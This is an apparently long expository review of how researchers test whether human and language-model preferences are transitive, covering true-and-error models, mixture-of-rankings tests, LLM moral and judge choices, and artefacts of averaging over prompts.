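A violation doesn't prove that preferences are intransitive either, because transitive preferences can be incomplete. Five options have only 120 complete rankings without ties, but Regenwetter and colleagues count 154,303 transitive relations, most of which leave some options unranked. People who have to choose between options they haven't ranked may fall back on some unrelated habit, and their choices could then violate the inequality even though their preferences contain no cycle.

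The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, as they are for the participant who chose a over e 15% of the time. The triangle-inequality test gave a p-value of 0.34 for this person, but Ranyard and colleagues report that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against a mixture of rankings. As an example of such a mixture, suppose someone follows each of the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd a fifth of the time. The predicted choice rates then depend only on how many steps apart two gambles are in the list abcde.

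| Steps apart | Participant's choices of the larger prize | Mixture of five transitive rankings | One cyclic set of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The mixture comes within two answers out of 20 for every pair, so the significance test unsurprisingly did not reject it. But it lies at the edge of what mixtures of rankings can produce, and most similar sets of choice probabilities fall just outside. The Bayes factor takes all of these similar sets into account, so it can count against mixtures in general even though this one fits well.

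The last column comes from a model that Ranyard and colleagues fitted to the same answers. In this model, the person always weighs both the difference in prizes and the difference in odds. The preference for the larger prize weakens steadily as the gambles get further apart, and beyond two steps it becomes a preference for better odds. The person therefore always prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a, and is more likely to choose the preferred gamble when the preference is stronger.

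Even telling these two sets of percentages apart would take about 200 answers per pair, ten times as many as Tversky collected. The cyclic model is more plausible psychologically, because the mixture needs rankings such as cdeab, which puts c first and b last even though b lies between a and c in both prize and odds. No other mixture of rankings gives exactly the same percentages, and it is hard to think of an attitude to risk that would produce this mixture.

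## The dispute over errors and independence in human choice data

The participant in Tversky's experiment who chose gamble a over e only 15% of the time could have followed several transitive rankings in turn or had one cyclic set of preferences. In a single round of questions about all ten pairs, someone who followed one ranking throughout would give transitive answers, while someone with cyclic preferences would usually give answers that contain cycles. The percentages do not show which happened, and Birnbaum notes that Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that would show this.

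Birnbaum makes the same criticism of the triangle-inequality test that Regenwetter and colleagues used. That test also reduces a person's answers to one percentage per pair, and opposite cycles can cancel out in those percentages.

### What the percentages leave out

Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that a person's choices were independent and that the choice probabilities stayed the same throughout the experiment. Independence means that, once we know those probabilities, an answer in one round does not help predict the answer to the same question in the next round or the answers to other questions. They put unrelated gambles between the questions to make these assumptions more likely to hold, but Birnbaum objects that they did not check whether this worked.

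If the assumptions hold, the percentages alone give us all the information the answers contain about the person's preferences. But if the person keeps one ranking for a while and then changes it, the combinations of answers give us more information than the percentages do. Birnbaum describes someone who judges each gamble by its prize multiplied by a weight for the chance of winning. As one parameter of that weight falls gradually from 0.7 to 0.4, the person's ranking of Regenwetter and colleagues' five gambles reverses, passing through other rankings on the way. This person would give more similar answers in neighbouring rounds than in distant ones.

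The triangle inequality holds even with drift of this kind, because rankings averaged over time are still a mixture of rankings. But drift undermines significance calculations, which treat the answers as independent. It also means that a researcher who keeps only the percentages has discarded the most direct evidence about cycles.

### The true-and-error model

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, a person has one fixed set of preferences, transitive or not, during a short block of questions, and sometimes answers against it by mistake. The preferences may change between blocks. The researcher asks about every pair twice in each block, with other questions in between, and treats any disagreement between the two answers as an error.

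For a single pair, let t be the share of blocks in which the person truly prefers x to y, and let e be the error rate, which must be below one half. Then

P(x both times) = t(1 − e)² + (1 − t)e²

P(y both times) = te² + (1 − t)(1 − e)²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

A person chooses x twice either by preferring x and making no errors, or by preferring y and making two. A person who chooses each option once has made exactly one error, whichever option they prefer, so t does not appear in the last line, and the rate of disagreement alone determines e.

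Suppose a person's two answers disagree in 18% of blocks, and the person chooses x 74% of the time overall. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives an error rate of 0.1, so t = (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. If the two answers were independent, they would disagree in 38% of blocks. Disagreement well below that level suggests that the preference lasts from one answer to the next.

Birnbaum applied this comparison to an experiment he had run with Gutierrez, in which 327 people answered ten questions about gambles twice each. On one question, 181 people took the safer gamble both times, although independence predicts about 143. The chi-square statistic for independence was above 76 on all ten questions, and 6.63 would have been enough to reject it at the 1% level. The true-and-error model fitted all ten. But people with different, unchanging tastes would produce the same result. Birnbaum's finding is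 a good objection to Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis of group totals, but not to their own experiment, which tested each person separately.

With three pairs, there are eight possible sets of true preferences, six rankings and two cycles. The model has a share of blocks for each of the eight and an error rate for each pair. Take the cycle in which the person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The ranking xyz differs from it only in the third pair. The probability that the person's answers form this cycle both times is

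t(cycle)·(1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²(1 − e₃)² + t(xyz)·(1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²e₃² + six similar terms

If all three error rates are 0.1, someone who truly holds the ranking xyz will produce the cycle by mistake 8% of the time, and twice in the same block only 0.7% of the time. Someone who truly holds the cycle will produce it twice in 53% of blocks. Repeated cycles are therefore much stronger evidence of intransitive preferences than single ones. To test transitivity, the researcher fits the model once with all eight patterns and once with the shares of both cycles set to zero, and checks whether the second fit is significantly worse.

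Birnbaum uses invented data to show what the percentages can hide. In his example, a person answers each question once in each of 200 rounds, choosing x over y 79.5% of the time, y over z 60% and z over x 59.5%. These percentages satisfy the triangle inequality.

| Pattern of answers | Rounds | Expected if answers are independent | Expected under the true-and-error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | 25 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
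| Cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) | 71 | 55.0 | 70.7 |
| xzy | 39 | 26.8 | 39.8 |
| zxy | 24 | 38.1 | 23.8 |
| yxz | 6 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| yzx | 18 | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| Reverse cycle | 11 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| zyx | 6 | 9.9 | 6.2 |

The last column is for a model in which the person truly holds the cycle in 66% of rounds and the ranking xzy in the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. The model's misfit is 0.10, compared with 26.71 for independence. Birnbaum found no combination of transitive preferences and errors with a misfit below 32.8.

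### Errors and fresh rankings

Birnbaum also thinks that a mixture of rankings that allows no errors can be too easy to reject. Some people choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative, with smaller prizes at the same odds, although nobody supposes they prefer it. If no ranking in the mixture puts the worse gamble first, even a 10% rate of such choices refutes the mixture once there are enough data. Under the true-and-error model, someone whose repeated answers disagree 18% of the time should choose the worse gamble 10% of the time.

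Regenwetter and colleagues accept error models for people who choose consistently, but they consider a theory "unsatisfying" if it needs error rates near 50% to explain why people often choose an option about half the time. They cite an earlier error model that needed error rates estimated at more than 25%. Asking each question twice partly answers this worry, because the researcher then estimates the error rate from how often the two answers disagree and cannot raise it at will to make the data fit transitivity.

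However, the estimate is right only if preferences last for the whole block. Suppose Jim's adviser moved to a random one of her three buildings before every question instead of once a day. Her ranking would be transitive each time, and her answers would be independent, with a majority of two thirds in every pair. The true-and-error model would count her changes of mind as errors. Its estimate would be a single cyclic set of preferences with an error rate of one third, and no combination of transitive preferences would fit.

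Birnbaum recognises that the two models make the same predictions when a person has only one true pattern. In the adviser's case, more questions of the same kind could not distinguish the models. The ambiguity disappears if the person answers more consistently, because a mixture of rankings cannot produce a three-option cycle in which each option is chosen over the next more than two thirds of the time.

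### Tests of independence

Separate prompts can make a language model's answers independent by design, but people remember earlier questions, learn and get tired. Birnbaum tested whether this mattered by reanalysing Regenwetter and colleagues' data. Each student answered 20 rounds of questions, which gives 190 pairs of rounds to compare. If choices are independent and their probabilities stay the same, rounds far apart should agree as often as neighbouring ones. For 15 of the 18 students, agreement fell with distance. The median correlation between distance and agreement was −0.58, and 15 or more negative correlations out of 18 would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

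In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), from Regenwetter's group, answered a 2012 paper in which Birnbaum had developed two tests of independence. They argued that nobody knew how often these tests would give false alarms, and that the results did not replicate within the same participants. They also objected that Birnbaum cited an existing test with known properties but did not use it.

Birnbaum's tests shuffle a person's answers to each question across rounds thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data look as irregular as the real data. This gives the comparison that a formula would otherwise give, so the lack of a formula is not a serious fault. Birnbaum replied that, in the critics' own simulations, a result he had reported as p = 0.05 came out as 0.047, so his method was slightly cautious. The failure to replicate is a more serious criticism, because real drift in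 a person's preferences should appear in more than one set of questions.

Other experiments do show change over time. *Risky decision making*, which used the true-and-error model, found that participants chose plainly worse gambles less often as the experiment went on. It also found very few people, if any, with truly cyclic preferences. Independence can therefore fail while preferences remain transitive. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) formalized this idea in a model where a person's true preferences drift gradually from one block to the next.

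### Sixty answers per pair

A stronger test of Birnbaum's position needed many repeated answers from each person and gambles likely to produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna had designed such gambles for a study of 100 people. In one example, a player draws a red, white or blue marble, each equally likely. Gamble X pays 15 on red, 15 on white and 3 on blue, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27 on red and 5 on white or blue. X pays more than Y on two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two, so someone who always takes the gamble that pays more on most colours will choose in a cycle.

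*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) found significant evidence of cycles in four of Butler and Pogrebna's eleven sets of three gambles. Birnbaum then used those four sets in a new experiment. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021; published in a journal in 2023) reports answers from 22 students who chose between each pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 blocks.

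Most students' usual pattern was a ranking, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of a cycle at least part of the time. Cycles made up an estimated 8% to 95% of these seven students' true patterns, depending on the student. Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly.

One of these three, whom Birnbaum calls S20, is the clearest example of cycles that the percentages can hide. In the last eight blocks, S20 gave the same cycle for all four sets of gambles in both repetitions, which makes 64 cyclic sets of three answers in a row. Over the whole experiment, however, S20 chose X over Y in the first set 45% of the time, Y over Z 100% and Z over X 33%. As proportions, these add up to 1.78, inside the range from 1 to 2 that a mixture of rankings allows. The totals for the other three sets were also within that range.

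The true-and-error model did not fit S20's answers well, and it failed significantly for two other students. Three such failures among 22 people would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand experiments, so this model is not a complete description either. But a cycle that a person repeats 64 times can be recognised without a statistical model.

The evidence for drift was also stronger than before. For 15 of the 22 students, answers differed significantly more often between distant blocks than between close ones. The change was modest, with students contradicting themselves on 13.5% of questions within a block and 18.1% between blocks. They completed all 30 blocks within two hours, so each block lasted about four minutes.

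Birnbaum reports that 12 students failed another test, which checks whether combinations of answers occur as often as independence predicts. This is weaker evidence of change over time, because he pooled each student's answers to the four sets of gambles. One student gave a cycle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the sets and the ranking ZXY on 113 of 120 for the other two. When pooled, such answers look like a mixture of two patterns, even though the student's answers to any one set hardly changed.

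The experiment is good evidence that some people can have cyclic preferences, but weak evidence of how common such preferences are. Birnbaum chose the four sets because they had produced the most cycles before. Even on these sets, the estimated share of cycles was 14%, down from 44% in Butler and Pogrebna's data. The tasks differed, though, because the earlier participants had to imagine two separate draws, while the students compared payments for the same marble.

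### Larger choice sets, Tversky's gambles and moral choices

Since 2020, researchers have extended the tests of choice percentages but have not settled the question of independence. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) tested the broad random utility model, which allows any mixture of rankings. They asked 141 people to choose six times from each of the 26 possible sets of two or more lotteries out of five.

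Choices from larger sets allow stricter tests. If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, adding a third option can never make them choose one of the original two more often, because an option that ranks first among all three also ranks above the other original option. Shoppers are known to break this rule when the new option is a decoy, clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other. With lotteries modelled on Tversky's, McCausland and colleagues found strong evidence against a mixture of rankings for only four people. For most of the others, the evidence favoured a mixture but was moderate at best.

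McCausland and colleagues state that they assume independent choices from unchanging probabilities. Even with choices from larger sets, their tests would miss some hidden cycles. For example, someone who alternates equally between two opposite cycles when choosing from pairs, and picks at random from larger sets, would satisfy every condition they tested.

Ranyard and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about transitivity, using data from Tversky's experiment and four replications. They compared transitive models with models in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in odds. For 41 of the 90 people with usable data, the best-supported model violated weak transitivity, and for 26 of those 41 it also violated the triangle inequality. Thirteen of the 90 had been selected because a pre-test suggested they were intransitive, which raises the count of 41 somewhat.

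Their best evidence is that they could predict who would violate weak transitivity from a separate set of answers. The data strongly supported models with such violations for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show them, but for only five of the 31 others. The violations are therefore a lasting feature of how some people choose, not statistical accidents. They need not come from cyclic preferences, because a person who switches among the same rankings on both occasions would also be predictable.

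Birnbaum has another objection to this family of models, which he raised against an earlier version. If people compare gambles one feature at a time, a feature that both gambles share should not affect their choice. He and Gutierrez offered people two gambles with the same chance of the larger prize, one paying $4.25 or $3.25 and the other paying $7.25 or $1.25. They estimated that 95% of people preferred the first gamble when the chance of the larger prize was 5%, but only 7% did when it was 95%. This counts against feature-by-feature comparison as a general account of choice. It is weaker evidence against Ranyard and colleagues' model, which they specified only for gambles that, like Tversky's, pay either one prize or nothing.

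Regenwetter and others extended the percentage-based approach to moral choices in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025). All 28 participants' choices were consistent with a single noisy ranking, and also with a mixture of rankings. The single-ranking model fit poorly when it allowed only low error rates. Most participants' choices were therefore too variable to come from one ranking that they nearly always followed. Variable choices also leave the most room for cycles that the percentages cannot reveal.

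The two sides disagree more about method than about transitivity. Birnbaum wrote in 2011 that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming", and he still finds that most people's usual preferences are transitive. Both sides accept that preferences can change, and both deny that a cycle in majority choices shows a cycle in any person's preferences. They disagree about how long a preference lasts and whether people make mistakes when they report it. Regenwetter and colleagues' test treats each answer as an independent and accurate report, while Birnbaum treats answers a few minutes apart as imperfect reports of the same preference.

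That disagreement matters most for people whose choices are variable. When cycles are frequent and errors are rare, the two methods can give the same result. Birnbaum describes an experiment by Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie in which five of 22 participants violated the triangle inequality. When Müller-Trede reanalysed the answers with the true-and-error model, he found significant cycles in the same five people.

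## Tests of transitivity on language models

Much of the dispute about human choices concerns whether a person's answers are independent. Researchers can make a language model's answers independent by sending each question in a separate call, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers.

Using separate calls meets one of Birnbaum's objections to tests based on percentages, but it also removes the evidence he would use instead. His true-and-error model detects changes in preference from correlations between answers within a block. Suppose a language model chooses x over y with probability 0.8 in separate calls. Two answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so the true-and-error model estimates an error rate of 0.2. The estimated share of blocks with a true preference for x is then (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 1. For any choice probability other than one half, the analysis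 likewise finds one fixed preference plus errors, so it counts any cycle among the majority choices as a true cycle. With separate calls, it is therefore a test of weak stochastic transitivity.

If a model's output probabilities are available, researchers do not need to sample its answers. With twenty answers per pair, an option with a choice probability of one half can easily be chosen anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time, which is why the human studies needed significance tests and Bayes factors. With exact probabilities, researchers only have to check whether the values are consistent with weak transitivity or with a mixture of rankings. The result is exact for one wording of the prompt, but other wordings have to be tested separately.

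Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the two permitted answers so that they add up to one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses their original total as a measure of completeness, since any remaining probability goes to other replies. When the total is near one, rescaling changes the probabilities little, but the high total may show only that the model follows the instruction to reply with a number.

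### Choices between gambles

An early test still relied on sampling. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, now old models, the kind of gambles that had produced cycles in people's choices. Three of the five sets came from Tversky and two from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. Each set had five gambles, and the questions came in six formats, with the odds as fractions or percentages and the prizes written in three ways. Each model answered each pair ten times in each presentation order, for 60,000 answers in all.

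Song and colleagues pooled the two orders and calculated 600 Bayes factors, one for weak transitivity and one for mixtures of rankings in each of 300 data sets. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, ten of them against mixtures and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, and none from the base models. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

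The Bayes factors for the base models consistently favoured mixtures over weak transitivity, but this does not show that the base models had better-ordered preferences. A model that chose every gamble half the time would produce a similar result. It would lie in the middle of the region that mixtures allow, so its answers would strongly support a mixture. They would provide almost no evidence about weak transitivity, because the blocks for all the possible patterns of majorities meet at that point.

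The sampling procedure may also have made indifferent models look more regular than they were. Song and colleagues reset the random seed before every question and used the same ten seeds throughout, so different questions shared the same random numbers and their answers were not independent. If a model ignores the gambles and answers "1" with probability 0.7, it will normally give the same number in both presentation orders for a given seed, and so choose each gamble once. Over ten seeds, every gamble then scores exactly 10 out of 20 in every pair. With fresh random numbers for each question, the counts would have scattered around 10.

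Song and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by reading exact probabilities from 20 open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used the same gamble sets and formats, which gave 30 tests per model, and averaged the two presentation orders. Base models passed the mixture test more often than instruction-tuned models (28.5 out of 30, compared with 24.9) but passed weak transitivity less often (19.9, compared with 24.4). Choice probabilities near one half would produce this pattern, because they easily satisfy the triangle inequality, while tiny departures from one half decide whether the majorities form a cycle.

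Two stricter standards, which require probabilities of at least 0.75 and at least 0.9, confirm that few of the models had firm preferences. As Song and colleagues write them, these standards apply only when the first two choices in a triad reach the threshold, so a model that chose at random would pass. The near-zero counts they report make sense only if every pair has to reach it. Across the ten temperatures, only two models, both 70-billion-parameter instruct versions of Llama 3, met either standard in the averaged data. The better of them met the 0.75 standard in nine tests and the 0.9 standard in five. Passes were much more common before averaging, which suggests that many firm choices depended on which gamble came first.

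Changing the temperature can remove a violation of the triangle inequality, but it cannot create or remove a violation of weak transitivity, because for a fixed prompt it never changes which answer is more likely. For example, choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, like those of Bob's adviser, violate the triangle inequality at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60, which satisfy it. The average number of mixture passes accordingly rose from 25.2 at temperature 0.2 to 28.1 at temperature 2.0. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to this flattening of the probabilities and do not interpret it as a gain in coherence. Researchers who report that a model's choices fit a mixture of rankings should therefore also report the temperature.

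Song and colleagues also write that models violated transitivity far more often than people do with these gambles. The evidence for that is weak, because the human studies counted only statistically significant violations. At temperature 1, about 89% of the models' data sets satisfied the mixture condition exactly. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, people's raw percentages satisfied it in 67% of data sets (36 of 54), although sampling error would have caused some of the failures. A fair comparison would sample twenty answers per pair from each language model and apply the statistical test used in the human studies.

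The cycles tended to run in the direction Tversky predicted, with models choosing the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were further apart. Of 6,000 triads, 222 were cyclic in this direction and 108 in the other. Fourteen models had more cycles in Tversky's direction than in the other, and five had fewer. These counts are suggestive, but many of the models are closely related, and one, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222 cycles. The tendency could come from a rule like the one Tversky described or from text about his experiment in the training data.

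The question format had a less consistent effect. In the 2025 study, eight of the 11 failures occurred when the questions gave the odds as percentages. But in the 2026 study, the pass rate for weak transitivity was 78% with percentages and 70% with fractions.

### Keeping earlier choices in view

A true-and-error analysis might become informative again if a model made several choices in one context and kept the same ranking throughout. Song and colleagues tested something close to this with twelve of their models by including each model's ten most recent choices in its prompts. They repeated the experiment with ten random orders of the questions.

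The record made the choices less consistent. The average number of passes out of 30 fell from 26.4 to 16.7 for mixtures and from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak transitivity. The order of the questions also had a large effect. Llama 2 13B Base passed the mixture test in all 30 cases with one order and in none with another. Models sometimes failed to repeat a choice even when the next question offered the same pair with the options swapped.

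Song and colleagues measured each choice probability after a different history of earlier choices, so a model could have had a transitive ranking at every step and still failed if that ranking changed as the history grew. The results still count against the idea that a model settles on one ranking at the start of a conversation and keeps it. A proper true-and-error analysis would need many runs for each order of the questions, but the experiment gives only one, because they always entered the more probable option as the model's choice.

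### Choices between moral violations

In *Do large language models rank moral values*, Wasson, Song and colleagues tested more recent models on moral violations, rather than on small differences in odds and prizes that were designed to be hard to compare. They gave each model two one-sentence scenarios and asked which was morally worse. In one scenario, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

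Each scenario violates one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Wasson and colleagues arranged the scenarios in six blocks, from most to least severe, with one scenario per principle in each block. The seven scenarios in a block make 21 pairs. Five models, six blocks and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of 21 exact choice probabilities.

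Each set went through three tests. The first checked for weak transitivity. The second checked whether a single ranking agreed with at least 90% of the model's choices in every pair. The third used a linear program to check whether a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities. The last column below counts the blocks in which swapping the options left the ranking or the cycles unchanged.

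| Model | Weak transitivity | One ranking at 0.9 | Mixture of rankings | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
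| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The models passed weak transitivity in 36 of 60 sets, far more than expected by chance. With seven options, random majorities form a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so coin tosses would probably not have produced a single pass. The models' choices clearly have structure, but its source is uncertain, because in 26 of 30 cases it changed when the options swapped places (last column).

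Some of these changes are small, and others are almost complete reversals. In the first block, GPT-5.2 only swapped two neighbouring principles, sanctity and authority, while Grok's two rankings disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs. This means that for each of those 20 pairs, Grok's more probable answer was the same number whichever scenario that number referred to.

A habit of this kind can create a ranking. Suppose a researcher lists the seven scenarios and, for every pair, shows the one higher on the list first. A model that always answered "1" would rank the scenarios in list order and pass all three tests. With the options swapped, it would rank them in reverse order and pass again. Grok's choices in the first block, with the options swapped, met both the 0.9 standard and the mixture test. Taken alone, they would look like the firm moral ranking of a coherent agent. Transitivity is therefore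 poor evidence of a moral ranking unless the ranking holds when the presentation order changes.

Two of the four stable results in the table are cycles. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave the same cycle in both orders. The three scenarios were a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general who says he would never buy an American product. Position cannot explain these cycles, since the majority in each comparison favoured the same scenario in either position. The models may have been responding to a different feature in each comparison, as the buyer of Christmas ornaments did.

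The scenarios also differ in severity within each block, by up to about a point on the five-point scale that human raters used. In every block, the raters judged the violation of physical care worse than the violation of loyalty. In the fourth, the physical care violation is swerving to run over a squirrel, and the loyalty violation is a coach's wife holding a bake sale for the rival team. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, but a model could produce this result by judging how bad each act is, without any view on which principle matters more. The transitivity tests do not depend on what the scenarios represent, and large differences in severity should, if anything, make the tests easier to pass.

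### Averaged moral choices

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities over the six blocks and two presentation orders. Four of the five models now passed both weak transitivity and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly the same, with physical care first and loyalty last, which is also how most people ranked them in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although it had failed in all 12 of its separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact. It is possible because the average of sets that fail the test can pass it, although the average of sets that all pass can never fail.

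They also write that the averaged choices matched no individual set. This is true of the rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. But GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block, and differs from its ranking in both orders of the third block only in the order of the top two principles. GPT-5.2's average therefore at least partly reflects a ranking that its separate choices also followed. Llama 4's averaged choices were less transitive than any of its separate sets. They contained 11 cyclic triads, out of a maximum of 14 for seven options, while no separate set had more than five.

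Regenwetter and others found that the choices of all 28 participants in their moral study were consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a mixture. They had to combine answers to different scenarios because researchers cannot read a person's choice probabilities directly. The closest equivalent for the language models is the averaged data, in which four of the five models also passed both tests. The 60 separate sets have no human counterpart, so they do not show that models are less consistent than people.

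### Few cycles but many failed tests

Mazeika and colleagues found that only about 2.5% of GPT-4o's triads were cyclic, and took this as a sign of coherence. Wasson and colleagues found that 40% of their sets failed weak transitivity, and concluded that the models' moral rankings were partial and unstable. The percentages differ mostly because the first is a share of triads and the second a share of sets. The cycles that Wasson and colleagues list make up 39 of 2,100 triads, or 1.9%.

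A set fails if any of its 35 triads is cyclic. If every triad had an independent 1.9% chance of being cyclic, about half of the sets would fail. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had only one cyclic triad, so reversing the majority in a single pair would have produced a perfect ranking. In five others, all the cyclic triads shared one pair, so a single reversal would also have been enough. As a result, 56 of the 60 sets have a ranking that agrees with at least 20 of the 21 majority choices. A utility model fitted to any of these 56 would be at least 95% accurate, even though 20 of them failed the transitivity test.

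*Aligning with Logic* (2024) samples subsets with a fixed number of items and scores a model by the fraction that are free of cycles. This score tends to fall as the subsets get larger, so a score for triads should not be used as an estimate for sets of seven, let alone for 500 outcomes.

The mixture test is even stricter. Suppose a model almost always follows the ranking xyz, choosing x over y and y over z with probability 0.999 each, and x over z with probability 0.99. Then 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 is 1.008, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities exactly. In practice, at least three of the eight sets that met the 0.9 standard failed the mixture test.

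With human data, a violation this small would never be significant. Wasson and colleagues allow for rounding in the computer's arithmetic but do not state how much, and an allowance for rounding would not cover a gap of nearly one percentage point. Reporting how far each set lies from the nearest mixture of rankings would be more informative, and others could calculate this from the published choice probabilities. The 13 passes out of 60 show how rarely the models fit a mixture exactly, but not how far the failures were from one.

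### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers to an instruction is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took answers from three models at a time and measured how often a judge's preferences among them violated transitivity. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened for 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from random choices. They attributed much of this to position bias in a judge that could not tell which answer was better.

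Xu and colleagues also propose a graded measure. For each pair in a triple, they compare the judge's probability with the one a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two pairs. This separates slight violations from large ones, but it also penalises transitive agents that do not fit the model. For example, an agent that ranks x above y and y above z, but errs in 20% of choices, chooses x over z and y over z equally often. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that it will choose x over y 50% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The measure would show a substantial deviation even though the agent's ranking never changes.

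Newer judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates are higher than they would be if the study counted all triads, because it leaves out some that could not have been cyclic. Still, the two newer models had higher rates than GPT-4o.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) shows how unevenly cycles can be distributed. Four judges compared summaries from eight systems for each of 30 documents. Cycles were rare overall, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. For the worst document, the judge Mistral Small 3.1 had cycles in 17 of 56 triads (30.4%), where the maximum possible is 20. An average over all documents would hide that this judge had almost no usable ranking for that one. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements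 over all instructions, with both presentation orders included, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared.

### Answers after reasoning

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because they could not read choice probabilities from the tokens after a model had reasoned. To test a model that reasons first, researchers have to sample complete replies and count the answers, which brings back the statistical problems of the human studies. Exact tests therefore provide little evidence about how a model would choose after reasoning. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive.

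There is some evidence that reasoning before answering helps models choose coherently. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested fairly small models from several families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, on four axioms of expected utility theory. For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in sets of three options and counted the sets without a violation. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more consistently than models that did not. The models could answer "Indifferent", which avoids the problems of forced choice, but a model that always gave this answer would be perfectly transitive.

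What the improvement shows is less clear. Three options make an easy test, since random strict choices among them are transitive three times out of four. Many of the questions also had an obvious scale for ranking the options. One moral example offers a lie that saves a life, the truth at the cost of a death, and silence at the cost of a death. A model that counts deaths can order these easily. In questions about money, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to choose the option with the highest expected value, and choices made by comparing calculated values are transitive. The scenarios about cats, mayors and bake sales have no such numbers to compare. Better arithmetic could therefore explain much of the improvement without any change in how models handle hard trade-offs.

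A model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 8B a choice between $20 and $30, the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not receive money and should therefore reply "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

A related test found that reasoning reduces inconsistency without removing it. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compares which of two gambles a model chooses with which it prices higher. The two methods disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and in 30.7% at the highest. These disagreements are not cycles among choices, so a model whose choices all followed one ranking and whose prices all followed another could still pass every transitivity test in this section.

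## What averaging over prompts and presentation orders does

Most studies of language models' preferences average choices over prompts or presentation orders before testing for coherence. Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both presentation orders. In *Do large language models rank moral values*, four of the five models looked transitive once their choices were averaged over scenarios and orders. Averaged choice probabilities describe how a model chooses when it receives one of the prompts at random. They can have a structure that no single prompt produces, or lack one that every prompt produces.

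### Rankings gained and lost

Suppose a researcher asks a model about a kayak (x), a horse (y) and ten dollars (z), using two wordings of the question, then averages the results. Each wording gives three values, p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(x,z).

| Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9, 0) | (0.55, 0.75, 0.45) | Both pass, average fails | Wording 2 fails, average passes |
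| (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.55, 0.4) | Both pass, average fails | Both pass, average passes |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.9) | (0.65, 0.65, 0.65) | Both fail, average passes | Both fail, average passes |

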